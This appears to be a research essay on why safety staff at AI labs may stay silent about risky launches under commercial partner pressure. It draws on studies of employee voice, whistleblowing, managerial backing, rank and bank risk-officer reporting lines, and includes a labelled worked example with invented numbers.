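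An objection to a partner's launch date can break several of these rules at once. The tests are unfinished, so the data are not solid. The people who could move the date are above the manager or at another company. The launch meeting may also include the partner's staff, and any criticism in front of them is embarrassing.

Rank also matters. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries. They found that a sense of powerlessness was a key reason employees stayed silent, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was weaker among employees who saw their supervisor as open to input.

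### Engineers whose clients wanted something harmful

Software engineers are a closer comparison with safety staff than civil servants are, and some of them work directly for outside clients. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work and interviewed 21 of them. The concerns ranged from a bug in one feature to the existence of an entire industry, and military uses were the most common subject. The participants volunteered, so the study cannot show how common any concern is among engineers generally. It probably also under-represents people who saw a problem and did nothing, since they have less to report.

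One engineer faced commercial pressure from outside his company. A client wanted software that rounded down the location of properties when assessing them for insurance, which would have wrongly denied cover to some people. The engineer, who had lived through a flood himself, suggested adding a third answer besides yes and no, so that someone could check properties near the boundary. The client cut him off and said she didn't care. After his own manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, he resigned.

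The client controlled the outcome, and the engineer's employer could punish him and wanted to keep the client happy. That combination discourages employees from speaking up. A consultant in the same study described this as routine, since a client's goodwill affects which contracts come next. The episode had a lasting effect on the engineer, who told the interviewers that he tried not to get too involved in most later jobs so that it would be easier to leave if someone asked him to do something unethical.

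Other objections went better. When the same engineer reported an apparent fault in safety software for construction cranes, his colleagues investigated at once and found a data-entry error. Several serious crane accidents had already made everyone nervous, and fixing the fault was in the company's interest. An engineer working on hospital software told his manager he would rather be disciplined or fired than take part in a rushed update, and management reconsidered whether it was necessary. The engineer said the rush was about money, but it cannot be determined whether the pressure came from a customer or his own company.

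Larger requests seemed more futile. An engineer at a payday lender said that objecting to the business model amounted to asking the founders to close the company: "It's not really a concern you can raise." Similarly, safety staff at an AI lab can ask for a better filter and leave a partner's product intact, but asking the lab to stop supplying the partner threatens the revenue that pays for its computing.

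Participants differed greatly in how well they could cope with losing their job. Some mentioned dependents, medical conditions or a visa that would require them to leave the country if they did not find another job quickly. Others found it easier to act because they had savings or no debts, and one had received life insurance money after his father's death. Hostile managers discouraged people from speaking up, but a few participants said a friendly boss also made speaking up harder.

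Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, asked 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area what they would do if they felt pressure to build something that restricted people's freedoms, such as a security feature that could help with surveillance. Seventy-four per cent said they would still build it, and 26 per cent said they would refuse or escalate the issue. The larger group may include people who would object to their manager before building the feature, so the survey does not show how many would stay silent. It also recorded what people expected to do, its sample was not representative, and developers, unlike safety staff, are not generally paid to look for dangers.

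There is less evidence about self-censorship inside frontier AI companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses what might happen if outsiders checked whether a lab was following its own safety framework. It lists self-censorship by employees as an obstacle, but also suggests that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't shared with upper management. Its argument draws on research in other fields, and it does not measure how often lab employees hold back.

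### A worked example

The following is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an employee speaks up if

p × B > r × C

where p is the chance that the objection works, B is the benefit if it does, r is the chance of retaliation and C is the cost of that retaliation to the employee. Let B be 100 and C be 60, in whatever units the employee uses to compare the two.

| Situation | p | r | p × B | r × C | Result |
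| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No backing from managers | 0.05 | 0.30 | 5 | 18 | Silence |
| Backing from managers | 0.20 | 0.10 | 20 | 6 | Voice |
| Backing, but a partner controls the release | 0.04 | 0.10 | 4 | 6 | Silence |

In this example, backing makes retaliation less likely and the objection more likely to work. If managers only promised protection, so that r fell to 0.10 and p stayed at 0.05, the employee would compare 5 with 6 and still say nothing. If managers only listened, so that p rose to 0.20 and r stayed at 0.30, the employee would compare 20 with 18 and narrowly decide to speak.

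In the last row of the table, the managers are as supportive as before, but the employee goes quiet because those managers no longer decide what happens. With r × C at 6, the employee would speak only if p were above 0.06, so a modest chance of persuading the partner would be enough to change the result, even if the lab had no veto over the partner.

The employee could also ask for something the lab does control, such as holding back the next version of the model until the partner agrees to a review. Suppose this is worth only 70, because the current version stays in use, but has a 0.10 chance of success. The expected value is then 7, which is more than 6, so the employee speaks.

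Personal circumstances also change the result. An employee with savings and other job offers might put C at 30, which lowers the cost side to 3, so speaking is worthwhile even when the partner controls the release. For someone whose visa depends on the job, C might be 250. That person would stay silent in the second row, despite the backing, because the cost side would be 25, which is more than 20.

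The weakest part of the formula is B. A researcher who was sure that an AI model would help someone kill thousands of people should put B so high that almost any chance of success would justify speaking, and the formula would predict that such people are never silent. But the danger is a forecast, so B must be discounted by the chance that the forecast is wrong. Halving B for a researcher who is only half sure leaves 10 against 6 in the second row and 2 against 6 in the third. Doubt about the evidence, the leading concern in the 2010 federal survey, therefore discourages speaking most where a partner has already made success unlikely.

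### What the arithmetic leaves out

Milliken and her co-authors liken the decision to stay silent to this kind of calculation but warn that it leaves out emotion. A frightened person more easily remembers times when speaking up went badly, and so may overestimate the risk. In the second row of the table, an employee who believed r was 0.40 when it was really 0.10 would compare 20 with 24 and say nothing. Announcing a new policy may not correct that belief if the employee still remembers what happened to a colleague.

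Duty can make people speak when they expect to fail. A tester may feel that reporting a danger is part of the job, whatever the launch committee does with the report. The formula could include this as p × B + D > r × C, where D is the value to the employee of having done the right thing, or of not having to live with silence. A D of 3 would reverse the third row, since 7 is more than 6. But adding a term whenever someone behaves unexpectedly makes the formula impossible to refute. It is probably better to accept that some people don't make this calculation at all. The engineer who refused to work on the hospital update talked about patients' lives and dared his manager to fire him.

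In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps critics inside an organisation, where they can argue, but it can also keep them quiet. One interviewee in the 2003 study would not go over her boss's head because she liked him and thought he would feel betrayed. Employees at an AI lab may be loyal to its mission as well as to people. An employee who believes the world is safer if the lab stays ahead of its rivals could see a public row with a major investor as a danger in itself.

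Whether employees speak up also depends on how they see themselves and which group they want to belong to. Safety staff have an advantage because finding problems is part of their professional identity and colleagues expect it. That advantage may shrink when the problem is a commercial deal. A tester who is confident about test results may feel out of place challenging a contract, and may worry that colleagues will start to see them as an activist rather than a scientist.

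Finally, the formula treats the employee as the only person who knows of the danger. Several people usually see the same test results, and each can hope that another will object. If an employee thinks there is a chance s that someone else will raise the concern just as effectively, speaking up adds only p × B × (1 − s). With backing from managers, this is 20 × (1 − s). Once s is more than 0.7, that is less than the 6 the employee expects to lose by speaking up. Five reviewers who are each 80 per cent sure that another will speak up will therefore all stay silent, even though each would have spoken up if no one else had known.

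Colleagues who discover that they share a worry can instead raise it together. One of the engineers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed thought that managers who could ignore one person's ultimatum might give in if they stood to lose a large group. In the example's terms, a joint objection raises p and probably lowers r, because it is harder to punish ten people than one. But somebody has to mention the worry to a colleague first, and at a lab where a partner's plans are confidential, that person may not know which colleagues are allowed to hear it.

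## How much does backing from managers matter?

Perceived backing is an employee's belief that managers will support and protect a person who objects. In the invented example, it was enough to make someone speak up who would otherwise have stayed silent, but real employees are less predictable. People who think well of their managers are more likely to say they would report a problem, but the link with actual reporting is weaker, and in one pooled analysis it was slightly negative. None of the studies below isolates pressure from an outside commercial party, so they apply only by analogy to a lab whose cloud provider is waiting for a model.

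How much backing from managers appears to matter depends a lot on how researchers measure speaking up. The cheapest method is to ask people what they would do (intention). Researchers can also ask what people did when they last saw a problem (reported behaviour), or stage a problem and watch what they do (observed behaviour). Measures of intention tend to overstate how readily people speak up, because objecting on a questionnaire carries no risk.

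### Open managers and safe teams

Much of this research relies on the concept of psychological safety, which Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) defines as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members of such a team don't expect the others to embarrass or punish them for admitting a mistake, asking for help or questioning a plan. Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more of it performed better. A team's confidence in its own abilities did not predict learning behaviour once she controlled for psychological safety.

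Psychological safety overlaps with perceived backing, but a team can have one without the other. Testers may freely admit errors to each other and still doubt that their manager would defend them in front of a partner who wants an earlier launch.

*Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (Detert and Burris, 2007) looked more directly at managers, in two studies at a chain of casual restaurants. In the first, 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts rated their general manager's behaviour and how much they spoke up. The second followed 223 shift managers over ten months and used ratings from their general managers. Openness, roughly a manager's willingness to listen to ideas and take them seriously, predicted speaking up more consistently than an inspiring leadership style. Psychological safety seemed to explain the link, which was strongest among the best performers.

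Both studies measure reported behaviour. When cooks rate both their manager and how often they speak up themselves, a cheerful cook may give high marks to both. Asking the general manager how often a shift manager speaks up avoids this, but a manager who listens well probably notices more of what people say. With either method, open managers could appear to have outspoken staff even if everyone spoke up equally often.

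Detert and Burris also studied a milder form of speaking up than objecting to a launch. They define "voice" as information that employees choose to offer to improve how the organisation works. By contrast, reporting that a model has failed is part of a tester's job, and acting on the report may lose the lab a contract.

*Employees' Social Context and Change-Oriented Citizenship*, a meta-analysis that pooled earlier results from 131 samples and 38,409 employees, similarly found that support from leaders, co-workers and the organisation each tended to go with more voluntary effort to change things at work. This held after allowing for job satisfaction, commitment and plans to quit, so the results are less likely to reflect only how happy people were.

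*See something, say something*, a more recent meta-analysis by Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, combined 49 studies with 50,856 participants on "safety voice", which means speaking up about workplace hazards to prevent harm. They approach it through social exchange theory, in which people repay good treatment. The title of their 2023 conference paper, *I Speak Up Because You Care*, reflects this idea.

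This reasoning only partly applies to an AI lab. A worker who reports a loose guard rail protects colleagues and usually saves the employer trouble, while a researcher who reports a dangerous model mostly protects strangers and may cost the employer a great deal. An employee grateful to a generous lab could repay it by giving a warning, or by staying quiet to protect the deal that pays for its servers.

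More studies of the same kind would not settle what causes what. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* reports that all 217 studies it covered used self-report and none observed behaviour. If satisfied people describe both their managers and themselves generously, further self-report studies would have the same bias.

### Leaders further up

An employee's own manager may be the first to hear a concern but often doesn't decide what to do about it. In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) drew attention to skip-level leaders, who in their study were two to five levels above the employee. They interviewed 89 people in two manufacturing units and two research and development units at a large high-tech company. They chose these units because staff there had given very different answers to a company survey about speaking up. Employees mentioned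 skip-level leaders nearly as often as their immediate supervisors.

The interviews describe whether employees thought it was safe or worthwhile to speak, but they give no effect size, and Detert and Treviño offered their conclusions as propositions for others to test. Still, the setting is more like an AI lab than a restaurant is, and the main finding is plausible, because a tester whose manager promises support will also remember how the head of research treated the last person who asked for more time.

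*Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015), a report by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, gives rough figures based on 2013 survey data from US employees. Employees reported misconduct 71 per cent of the time when they believed that top management was committed to ethics, 69 per cent when they believed that supervisors were, and 56 per cent when ethics seemed a lower priority. These figures come from employees' accounts of what they had done, and a difference of 13 to 15 points is large enough to matter. But the figures cannot separate the effect of top managers from that of supervisors, because companies with one kind of committed leader probably tend to have the other.

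### Managers and co-workers together

Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) did some of the most useful work on this question, because they measured intention, reported behaviour and observed behaviour in turn. They assessed ethical leadership with questions such as whether a supervisor set a good example, talked about doing the right thing and kept promises. Ethical leadership in this sense is close to backing, though a supervisor can do all of these things without ever having defended an objector. The researchers expected an ethical supervisor to matter more where co-workers were ethical too.

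| Participants | What was measured | Supervisor's link with reporting | Role of co-workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 197 newly hired food salespeople | Intention | Correlation of 0.28 | Supervisor mattered only where co-workers seemed ethical |
| 6,554 employees of 16 firms who had seen misconduct | Reported behaviour (51% had reported it) | Correlation of 0.18 | Supervisor mattered much more where co-workers seemed ethical |
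| 116 adults in a staged team task | Observed behaviour (47% mentioned the cheating) | No detectable effect alone | Supervisor mattered only where teammates objected |

A correlation of 0.18 is small. On its own, the rating of the supervisor accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in who reported. In the regression, one extra point for the supervisor on a five-point scale raised the odds of reporting by about a third for someone with average co-workers, which would take the share who report from 51 per cent to about 58. A lab would benefit from seven more warnings for every hundred problems that staff notice, but most of the problems that now go unreported would still go unreported.

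The salespeople's answers show how little stated intentions can reveal about what people will do. They averaged 6.3 out of 7 on willingness to report misconduct, but they were in their fifth week in the job and their employer distributed the survey. Among the employees of other firms who had seen misconduct, about half had not told anyone responsible.

The experiment is the best evidence on causation, because the researchers chose the leader's behaviour. Participants believed they were in an online team of six, competing for a $300 prize by writing a business analysis without using the internet. The experimenter controlled the other five accounts. In a message to participants, the supposed leader either stressed fairness and following the rules and asked them to raise any problems afterwards, or stressed winning and told them that results were what mattered. Halfway through, a teammate announced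 that they had looked up the answer on a phone, and three others either objected or congratulated the cheat. At the end, the experimenter asked how the task had gone and recorded whether the participant mentioned the cheating.

The leader's message made no detectable difference by itself. A principled leader increased reporting only when teammates had also objected, and this combined effect was barely statistically significant. Mayer and his co-authors point out that participants got several messages from teammates and only one from the leader, so the design may have exaggerated the influence of colleagues. The participants were also about 20 years old on average and had no career at stake.

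Even so, in all three studies a supportive manager had less effect when colleagues were unsupportive. A tester in a launch meeting may care as much about whether the product engineers roll their eyes as about what the manager has promised. Colleagues who own shares in the company, or whose work for the quarter depends on the launch, have their own reasons to want the tester to stop talking.

Fear of retaliation helped to explain the results in the second and third studies, but futility did not explain them in the third, the only one that measured it. This seems to conflict with the federal surveys, in which people who kept quiet mentioned futility more than fear. The task may have been too short for futility to matter. As Mayer and colleagues suggest, people who will never see their teammates again have little reason to care whether anyone acts on a report. Safety staff have more reason to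 care, because they have to live with the consequences of launching a model.

### Intending and doing

In this literature, the gap between intention and action is widest for supervisor support. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with intending to blow the whistle than with doing it. Supervisor support correlated positively with intention (0.28) but negatively with actual reporting (−0.12), according to Mayer and colleagues, who cite the figures as a reason for studying actual behaviour.

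People with a supportive boss may settle problems in conversation and never need to file a report, so fewer reports would not show that support makes people keep quiet. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran speculated that employees may instead want to protect a boss who has been good to them.

Reverse causation could also produce the negative figure. Researchers usually ask whistleblowers about their managers after the report, when the managers have already reacted to it. Suppose 100 employees see wrongdoing, half of them with supportive managers, and that support really does help: 30 of those 50 report it, against 20 of the other 50. Now suppose that 11 of the 30 have a bad experience and come to regard their managers as unsupportive. That is 37 per cent, close to the share of identified whistleblowers in the 2010 federal survey who described reprisal or a threat of it. These invented numbers would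 give the following results:

| | Reported | Kept quiet | Share who reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager seemed supportive beforehand | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Manager seemed unsupportive beforehand | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Manager seemed supportive in a later survey | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| Manager seemed unsupportive in a later survey | 31 | 30 | 51% |

A researcher with only the later survey would conclude that support made no difference, although it had raised reporting by half. A survey can also overstate the effect of support, because an employee whose report got a warm reception will rate the manager more highly afterwards. Without a measurement from before the incident, nobody can tell which error is larger.

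*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) tested many explanations at once using the 2010 federal survey. It compared 1,764 employees who had reported wrongdoing to someone able to act with 1,312 who had seen it and told nobody. Satisfaction with leaders did not predict whether people said they would report wrongdoing or whether they had reported it. One extra point of satisfaction was associated with 2 per cent lower odds of reporting, with a plausible range from about 10 per cent lower to 6 per cent higher.

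This result comes from a large sample and is evidence against the view that good managers are the answer, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The survey asked employees whether their supervisor gave useful and timely feedback and whether they were satisfied with more senior managers, but not whether those managers would defend someone who objected. Employees who thought their organisation treated people fairly had somewhat higher odds of reporting (13 per cent per point), and fairness may be closer to what a potential objector wants to know.

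The strongest predictor was concern for people outside the organisation, which raised the odds by 32 per cent per point. Doubts about the seriousness or proof of the wrongdoing lowered them by 17 per cent, and concerns about loyalty by 12 per cent. Fear of reprisal was linked to weaker intentions to report, but not to actual reporting.

That last finding appears to contradict Mayer and his co-authors, who found that employees reported less when they feared retaliation, but the two groups of researchers meant different things by fear. Mayer's team asked about being seen as a troublemaker or a snitch. The federal questions on reprisal were mostly about promotions, bonuses, training and appraisals. Worries about looking disloyal or damaging relationships with co-workers were counted under loyalty, which did predict silence. Read this way, both studies suggest that social punishment discourages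 people more than formal punishment does, as do the interviews by Milliken and colleagues.

Dungan and colleagues also asked 150 online workers what would make someone at their organisation blow the whistle. The workers put protection from reprisal, fear of reprisal and organisational fairness at the top, but only concern for others and loyalty predicted their own stated willingness to report. People may be poor judges of what motivates them, which is a reason for caution about interview studies that rely on employees' explanations, including Detert and Treviño's. The evidence for this would be stronger if the 150 workers had faced a real decision.

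Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, complained that scholars kept repeating the worry that people's answers to hypothetical questions may not match what they do, but had hardly advanced beyond the 2005 meta-analysis. If 90 per cent of a lab's researchers say in a survey that they would report a dangerous test result, the lab has learned very little about what they will do two weeks before a partner's conference.

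### Why senior people may not object first

In *Hierarchical rank and principled dissent* (2017), Jessica Kennedy and Cameron Anderson found that higher rank made people less likely to object to unethical practices. Yet junior employees often wait for somebody senior to speak, because a senior colleague has more influence and can seem to have a duty to step in.

Their explanation is that people with higher rank identify more strongly with their group or organisation, so they see its unethical practices as more ethical than people lower down do and find less to object to. On this account, a senior manager who says nothing usually has no worry, rather than one they are afraid to voice. Perceived backing would then be irrelevant to that manager, because they have no objection to raise.

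Kennedy and Anderson ran three studies. The first used existing survey data on more than 11,000 employees and found less dissent at higher ranks. This alone is weak evidence that rank reduces dissent, because organisations may promote people who don't make trouble. The other two were experiments in which the researchers assigned rank, so earlier promotions could not explain the difference. The experiments also supported identification as one reason for the effect.

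The effect could be stronger in people who have been senior for years than in volunteers who hold a rank for one experimental session. An executive who has negotiated a partnership, defended it to the board and received shares whose value depends on it has many more reasons to identify with the company than a volunteer has to identify with a group they have just begun to lead. Seniority also brings legal duties and access to information, which could weaken the effect, as when Dario Amodei found Microsoft's veto in the 2019 contract.

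Other evidence on rank is mixed. Dungan and his co-authors added supervisory status, years of service and education to their analysis of the federal survey, but the three together did not significantly improve its predictions of who reported. In a field study of messages to leaders, MacMillan et al. (2020) found that higher-ranking employees were more likely to prioritize sending warnings about threats.

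The findings of MacMillan et al. and Kennedy and Anderson conflict less than they first seem to. Someone who identifies with an organisation has good reason to warn it about a threat, but also a reason to think well of what it does. Senior people could therefore be quicker to report something that endangers the company than to notice a danger the company creates. Safety staff can often describe the same launch as either kind of danger. An early release might help someone build a weapon, and it might also lead to a lawsuit that ruins the lab. If this reading is right, a researcher who needs a vice-president's help might do better to mention the risk of a lawsuit first, though nobody has tested that at a lab.

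Senior people would also be judged less harshly for objecting. *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?* (Wellman, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) studied how people react to someone who takes a principled stand. According to the summary in Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, people saw objectors without a leadership position as more hostile and unfriendly than those who kept quiet, and this effect was weaker for leaders. Taken with Kennedy and Anderson's work, this suggests that the people who can object with the least social backlash are also less likely to notice anything wrong.

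Safety staff who wait for a senior manager to object first risk waiting for an objection that never comes, and misreading the silence. A tester may begin to doubt the results, reasoning that the chief scientist would have stopped the launch if they were really alarming. But the chief scientist may be less alarmed because of rank, or may have seen only a summary. It makes more sense to send senior colleagues the evidence early and ask them directly what they make of it than to infer their view from their silence.

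Some of the best-known objectors at OpenAI were senior, including Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, the latter in the 2023 dispute with the company's chief executive. These cases are weak evidence against Kennedy and Anderson, because journalists and courts take an interest in what co-founders and research leaders say, while a tester who objected to the same thing might have left no public record.

### AI ethics staff without much support

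The studies so far come from restaurants, factories, government offices and laboratories. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology company staff whose job was to bring ethical concerns into AI product development. Their companies had published principles that had little connection with daily practice. Staff had to persuade product teams one at a time, and they took on great personal risk when they raised problems.

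The interviews point to three obstacles. Product launches took priority over ethics. Companies rewarded measurable results, and ethical harm is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that staff relied on. The risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds, who may already have had less standing with the teams they had to convince.

Backing usually comes from a particular manager and can disappear when that manager moves to another team, so the effect of reorganisations matters in research on supportive managers, though it is easy to overlook. A researcher who raises a concern in March with a manager's encouragement may have a new manager in June who knows only that the researcher delayed something. Written records and formal roles would remain after a supportive manager left, which is one reason to look at procedures as well as personalities.

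Ali and her co-authors interviewed ethics staff, not the testers and alignment researchers at today's leading labs. Testers generally find it easier than ethics staff to produce numbers, since they can report how often a model gave dangerous help. The pressure the interviewees described came from their companies' own launch schedules and targets. Some of it may have started with customers or investors, but the study does not trace it to them. Like the other interview studies, it cannot show how much better the same people would have fared with more support.

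### When the manager does not control the decision

A tester might have an excellent manager at a lab whose chief executive needs the partner's servers. The manager can give the tester a fair appraisal and take the concern to senior management as the team's view, so that nobody has to know who raised it. But the manager cannot change the launch date or promise much about how the chief executive will react. When Microsoft went ahead with Bing against OpenAI's advice, backing from everyone at OpenAI might have made it safer for a tester to object, but it could not have stopped the launch.

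A manager's backing probably reduces people's fear of speaking up more than their sense that it is futile. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) found that speaking up to leaders helps a unit when those leaders are receptive and have the power to act. When nobody acts on what people say, speaking up can do harm and make later attempts harder. A well-meaning manager without power could therefore make matters worse over time by encouraging people to speak, because when nothing happens they learn that even a good boss cannot get results.

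Staff may also withhold bad news from a manager they like. MacMillan et al. had expected employees on good terms with their leader to send more information about threats, but found that they sent less. The study does not establish why. Those employees might have assumed that the leader already knew. But a tester who sees a manager caught between the safety team and the chief executive might well decide not to add to the manager's problems. At a lab under outside pressure, such a manager could help by saying early and explicitly that awkward reports are welcome.

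Researchers have studied questions related to outside pressure but have not isolated its effect. Dungan and colleagues used a federal survey that asked employees whether they would report a contractor or vendor, but they combined those answers with answers about supervisors, co-workers and others into a single score. Even separate answers would be only loosely comparable, because a government agency normally pays its vendors and can replace them, whereas an AI lab may depend on its cloud provider for both money and computing power. Noort, Reader and Gillespie, in *Speaking Up to Prevent Harm*, sorted 256 influences on safety voice from 48 articles into individual, group, institutional and external levels. Their theory therefore includes outside forces, but they did not test what happens when a partner pushes for a launch. The engineer whose insurance client wanted rounded-down locations faced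 a hostile manager as well as a hostile client, so we cannot tell from his case what a supportive manager would have changed.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could adapt the online team task so that some participants have a leader who promises to support anyone who raises a problem and others have one who promises nothing. For half of each group, the leader would decide whether to submit the flawed work. For the other half, the decision would belong to a paying client who has already asked for it. If backing works mainly by reducing fear, it should increase reporting in both halves. If it works by making people think they can change the decision, it should increase reporting much less when the client decides.

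*Speaking up at Work* (2026) notes that early research mostly treated supervisors as the people who receive and encourage employee voice, and that scholars have begun to ask how supervisors respond to it and why some do not act on it. One explanation worth testing is that some supervisors agree with the employee but have no authority over the customer. Until someone studies this at an AI lab, bank risk officers offer a partial comparison, because they review deals that their own employers want to close.

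## Do reporting lines and dissent procedures make a difference?

Bank risk officers and safety staff at AI labs are both paid by an employer they may have to tell to stop. Banks and nuclear regulators have argued for decades about whom such staff should report to and what should happen when they object. Their evidence is mixed, but it is better than anything the AI industry has.

A reporting line is the chain of people who can assign, assess and overrule an employee's work. It determines whether an objection to a partner's launch date goes to the person who promised that date. A lab can put its safety staff in roughly four places.

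| Where safety staff sit | Who can overrule them on a launch | Who can reassign or dismiss them | Who controls their money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under a product head | The product head | The product head | The product head |
| Under the chief executive | The chief executive | The chief executive | The chief executive |
| With direct access to the board | The chief executive at first, then the board | Usually the chief executive, unless the board has kept that power | Usually the chief executive, within a budget the board approves |
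| Outside the lab, as a reviewer | The lab, unless a law or contract makes the review binding | The lab cannot reassign the reviewer but can end the contract | Whoever pays the fee, normally the lab |

Testers who report to a product head see the model early, and a manager who wants a safe product can get a fault fixed the same day. This arrangement becomes a problem when the product head has agreed a date with a cloud provider, because the person committed to that date also hears the tester's objection, writes the tester's appraisal and decides whether the tester stays on the project.

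If safety staff report to the chief executive, the product head no longer has those powers. But chief executives negotiate with investors and partners themselves, so under outside pressure this may only move the conflict to the chief executive's office.

Access to the board helps safety staff challenge a chief executive, but it can mean very little. If the chief executive still sets the safety head's pay, speaking frankly to directors is risky. It would be less risky if the board alone could dismiss the safety head. Directors also depend on others for information; at OpenAI, an employee had to tell a board member about the Indian test. And investors and staff can defeat a board, as they did at OpenAI in November 2023.

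An outside reviewer has no career at the lab to protect but may want the contract renewed. On OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, the outside party was the company's commercial partner. Under its technical authority system, NASA keeps safety engineers within the organisation but pays them from outside the project they check, in an attempt to make their funding independent of that project.

### Risk officers at banks

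A chief risk officer oversees risk across a whole bank. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, asked whether it mattered whom that officer reported to. They recorded how US banks were organised in 2006, before the crisis, and compared their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They had basic data on 372 banks, but only 85, mostly large ones, disclosed enough about reporting lines. Shares in those 85 banks lost 26 per cent on average.

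Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points better than banks with no recorded line to either the board or the chief executive. Banks whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points worse. Both figures allow for differences in size, capital and lending, and return on equity showed the same pattern.

These differences are very large, but they depend on very few banks. Seven had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven had done 70 points worse for an unrelated reason, that group's average would have fallen by 10 points.

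The reporting lines date from 2006, so the crisis cannot have caused them. But a cautious bank may choose both safer loans and a more independent risk officer, and the officer would then get credit for the bank's caution. Aebi and his co-authors acknowledge this problem but had no good statistical way to solve it.

Some of their other results are at least as relevant to AI labs. Giving the risk officer a seat on the executive board made no detectable difference to returns. Having a risk committee was associated with worse returns unless the committee met often. In the main estimates, the association turned positive only when the committee met more than six times a year, and the median committee met four times.

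Banks with more large institutional shareholders also did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholders' wealth, which meant taking risks that looked profitable until the crisis. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants safety staff to report to the board. Directors who are worried about the share price may be no more willing than the chief executive to hear about a delay, and directors of a lab that has just listed on the stock market have more reason to worry.

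Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the strength of the whole risk function instead of a single reporting line. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies that held 78 per cent of US banking assets at the end of 2007. Their index combined six facts about each company:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people
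- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

Pay is a useful thing to include, because a bank can easily give someone a title but seldom ignores someone it pays as much as its top executives. By 2008 every company in the sample had a risk officer or equivalent, so having one no longer distinguished careful banks from careless ones. Even in 2009, only 43.5 per cent had one among their five best-paid executives.

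Ellul and Yerramilli measured risk mainly by the average fall in a company's shares on its worst 5 per cent of trading days, which was 4.7 per cent across the sample. When a company's index rose by one standard deviation, its average fall on those days was about 13 per cent smaller the next year, or roughly 4.1 per cent instead of 4.7. This estimate compares each company with itself over time, so it rules out a permanently cautious culture as the explanation, but not a change of culture. For example, a frightened bank might cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that such changes could not entirely account for the result, but conceded that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

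They also found that the companies that suffered the worst falls in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk functions afterwards any more than the others did. This suggests that a lab that expects to fix its reporting lines after a first accident may not do so.

### What happened when the law required risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 came closer to an experiment, because it required some banks to create arrangements that others already had. Listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and that committee.

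Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to study a law that required banks above certain sizes to have risk committees and risk officers. They compared banks that had to change with those that already complied, and also compared banks just above each size threshold with those just below it. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but neither the committees nor the officers seem to have caused the fall. One comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased risk.

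Balasubramanyan and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of effect. Banks may have treated the rules as a nuisance and given the new officers no power, or the officers may not have been good enough to catch serious problems. A third possible explanation is that the law required officers to report to the chief executive as well as to the committee, so it did not test reporting to the board alone, which did so well in the 2012 study.

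*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) reported that after many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century, their holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply. The study attributes this partly to the officers, who wanted to maximise risk-adjusted returns and so favoured the derivatives. In a University of Toronto article, Kim Pernell, who worked on the study, suggests that the appointments also led other managers to believe someone else was handling risk, so they became less cautious.

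The same thing could happen at a lab, where a product engineer who would once have worried about a model might assume that the safety team has checked it. A safety team without power could then be worse than none, because the lab would have lost the engineer's caution and gained nothing.

Counting how many of the four banking studies found a benefit would overstate the evidence. The study of compulsory appointments has the best design, and it found no benefit from the posts themselves. The studies that found a benefit looked at rank, pay and reporting lines, which banks had mostly chosen for themselves. A strong risk function may work only where the people in charge want one, or it may do little anywhere and simply be more common at careful banks. None of these studies recorded whether a risk officer ever objected to a deal, which is what a safety researcher would most like to know.

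### Hotlines that people use

Employees can also bypass the reporting line through a hotline or web form. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses data from a company that runs such systems, covering nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

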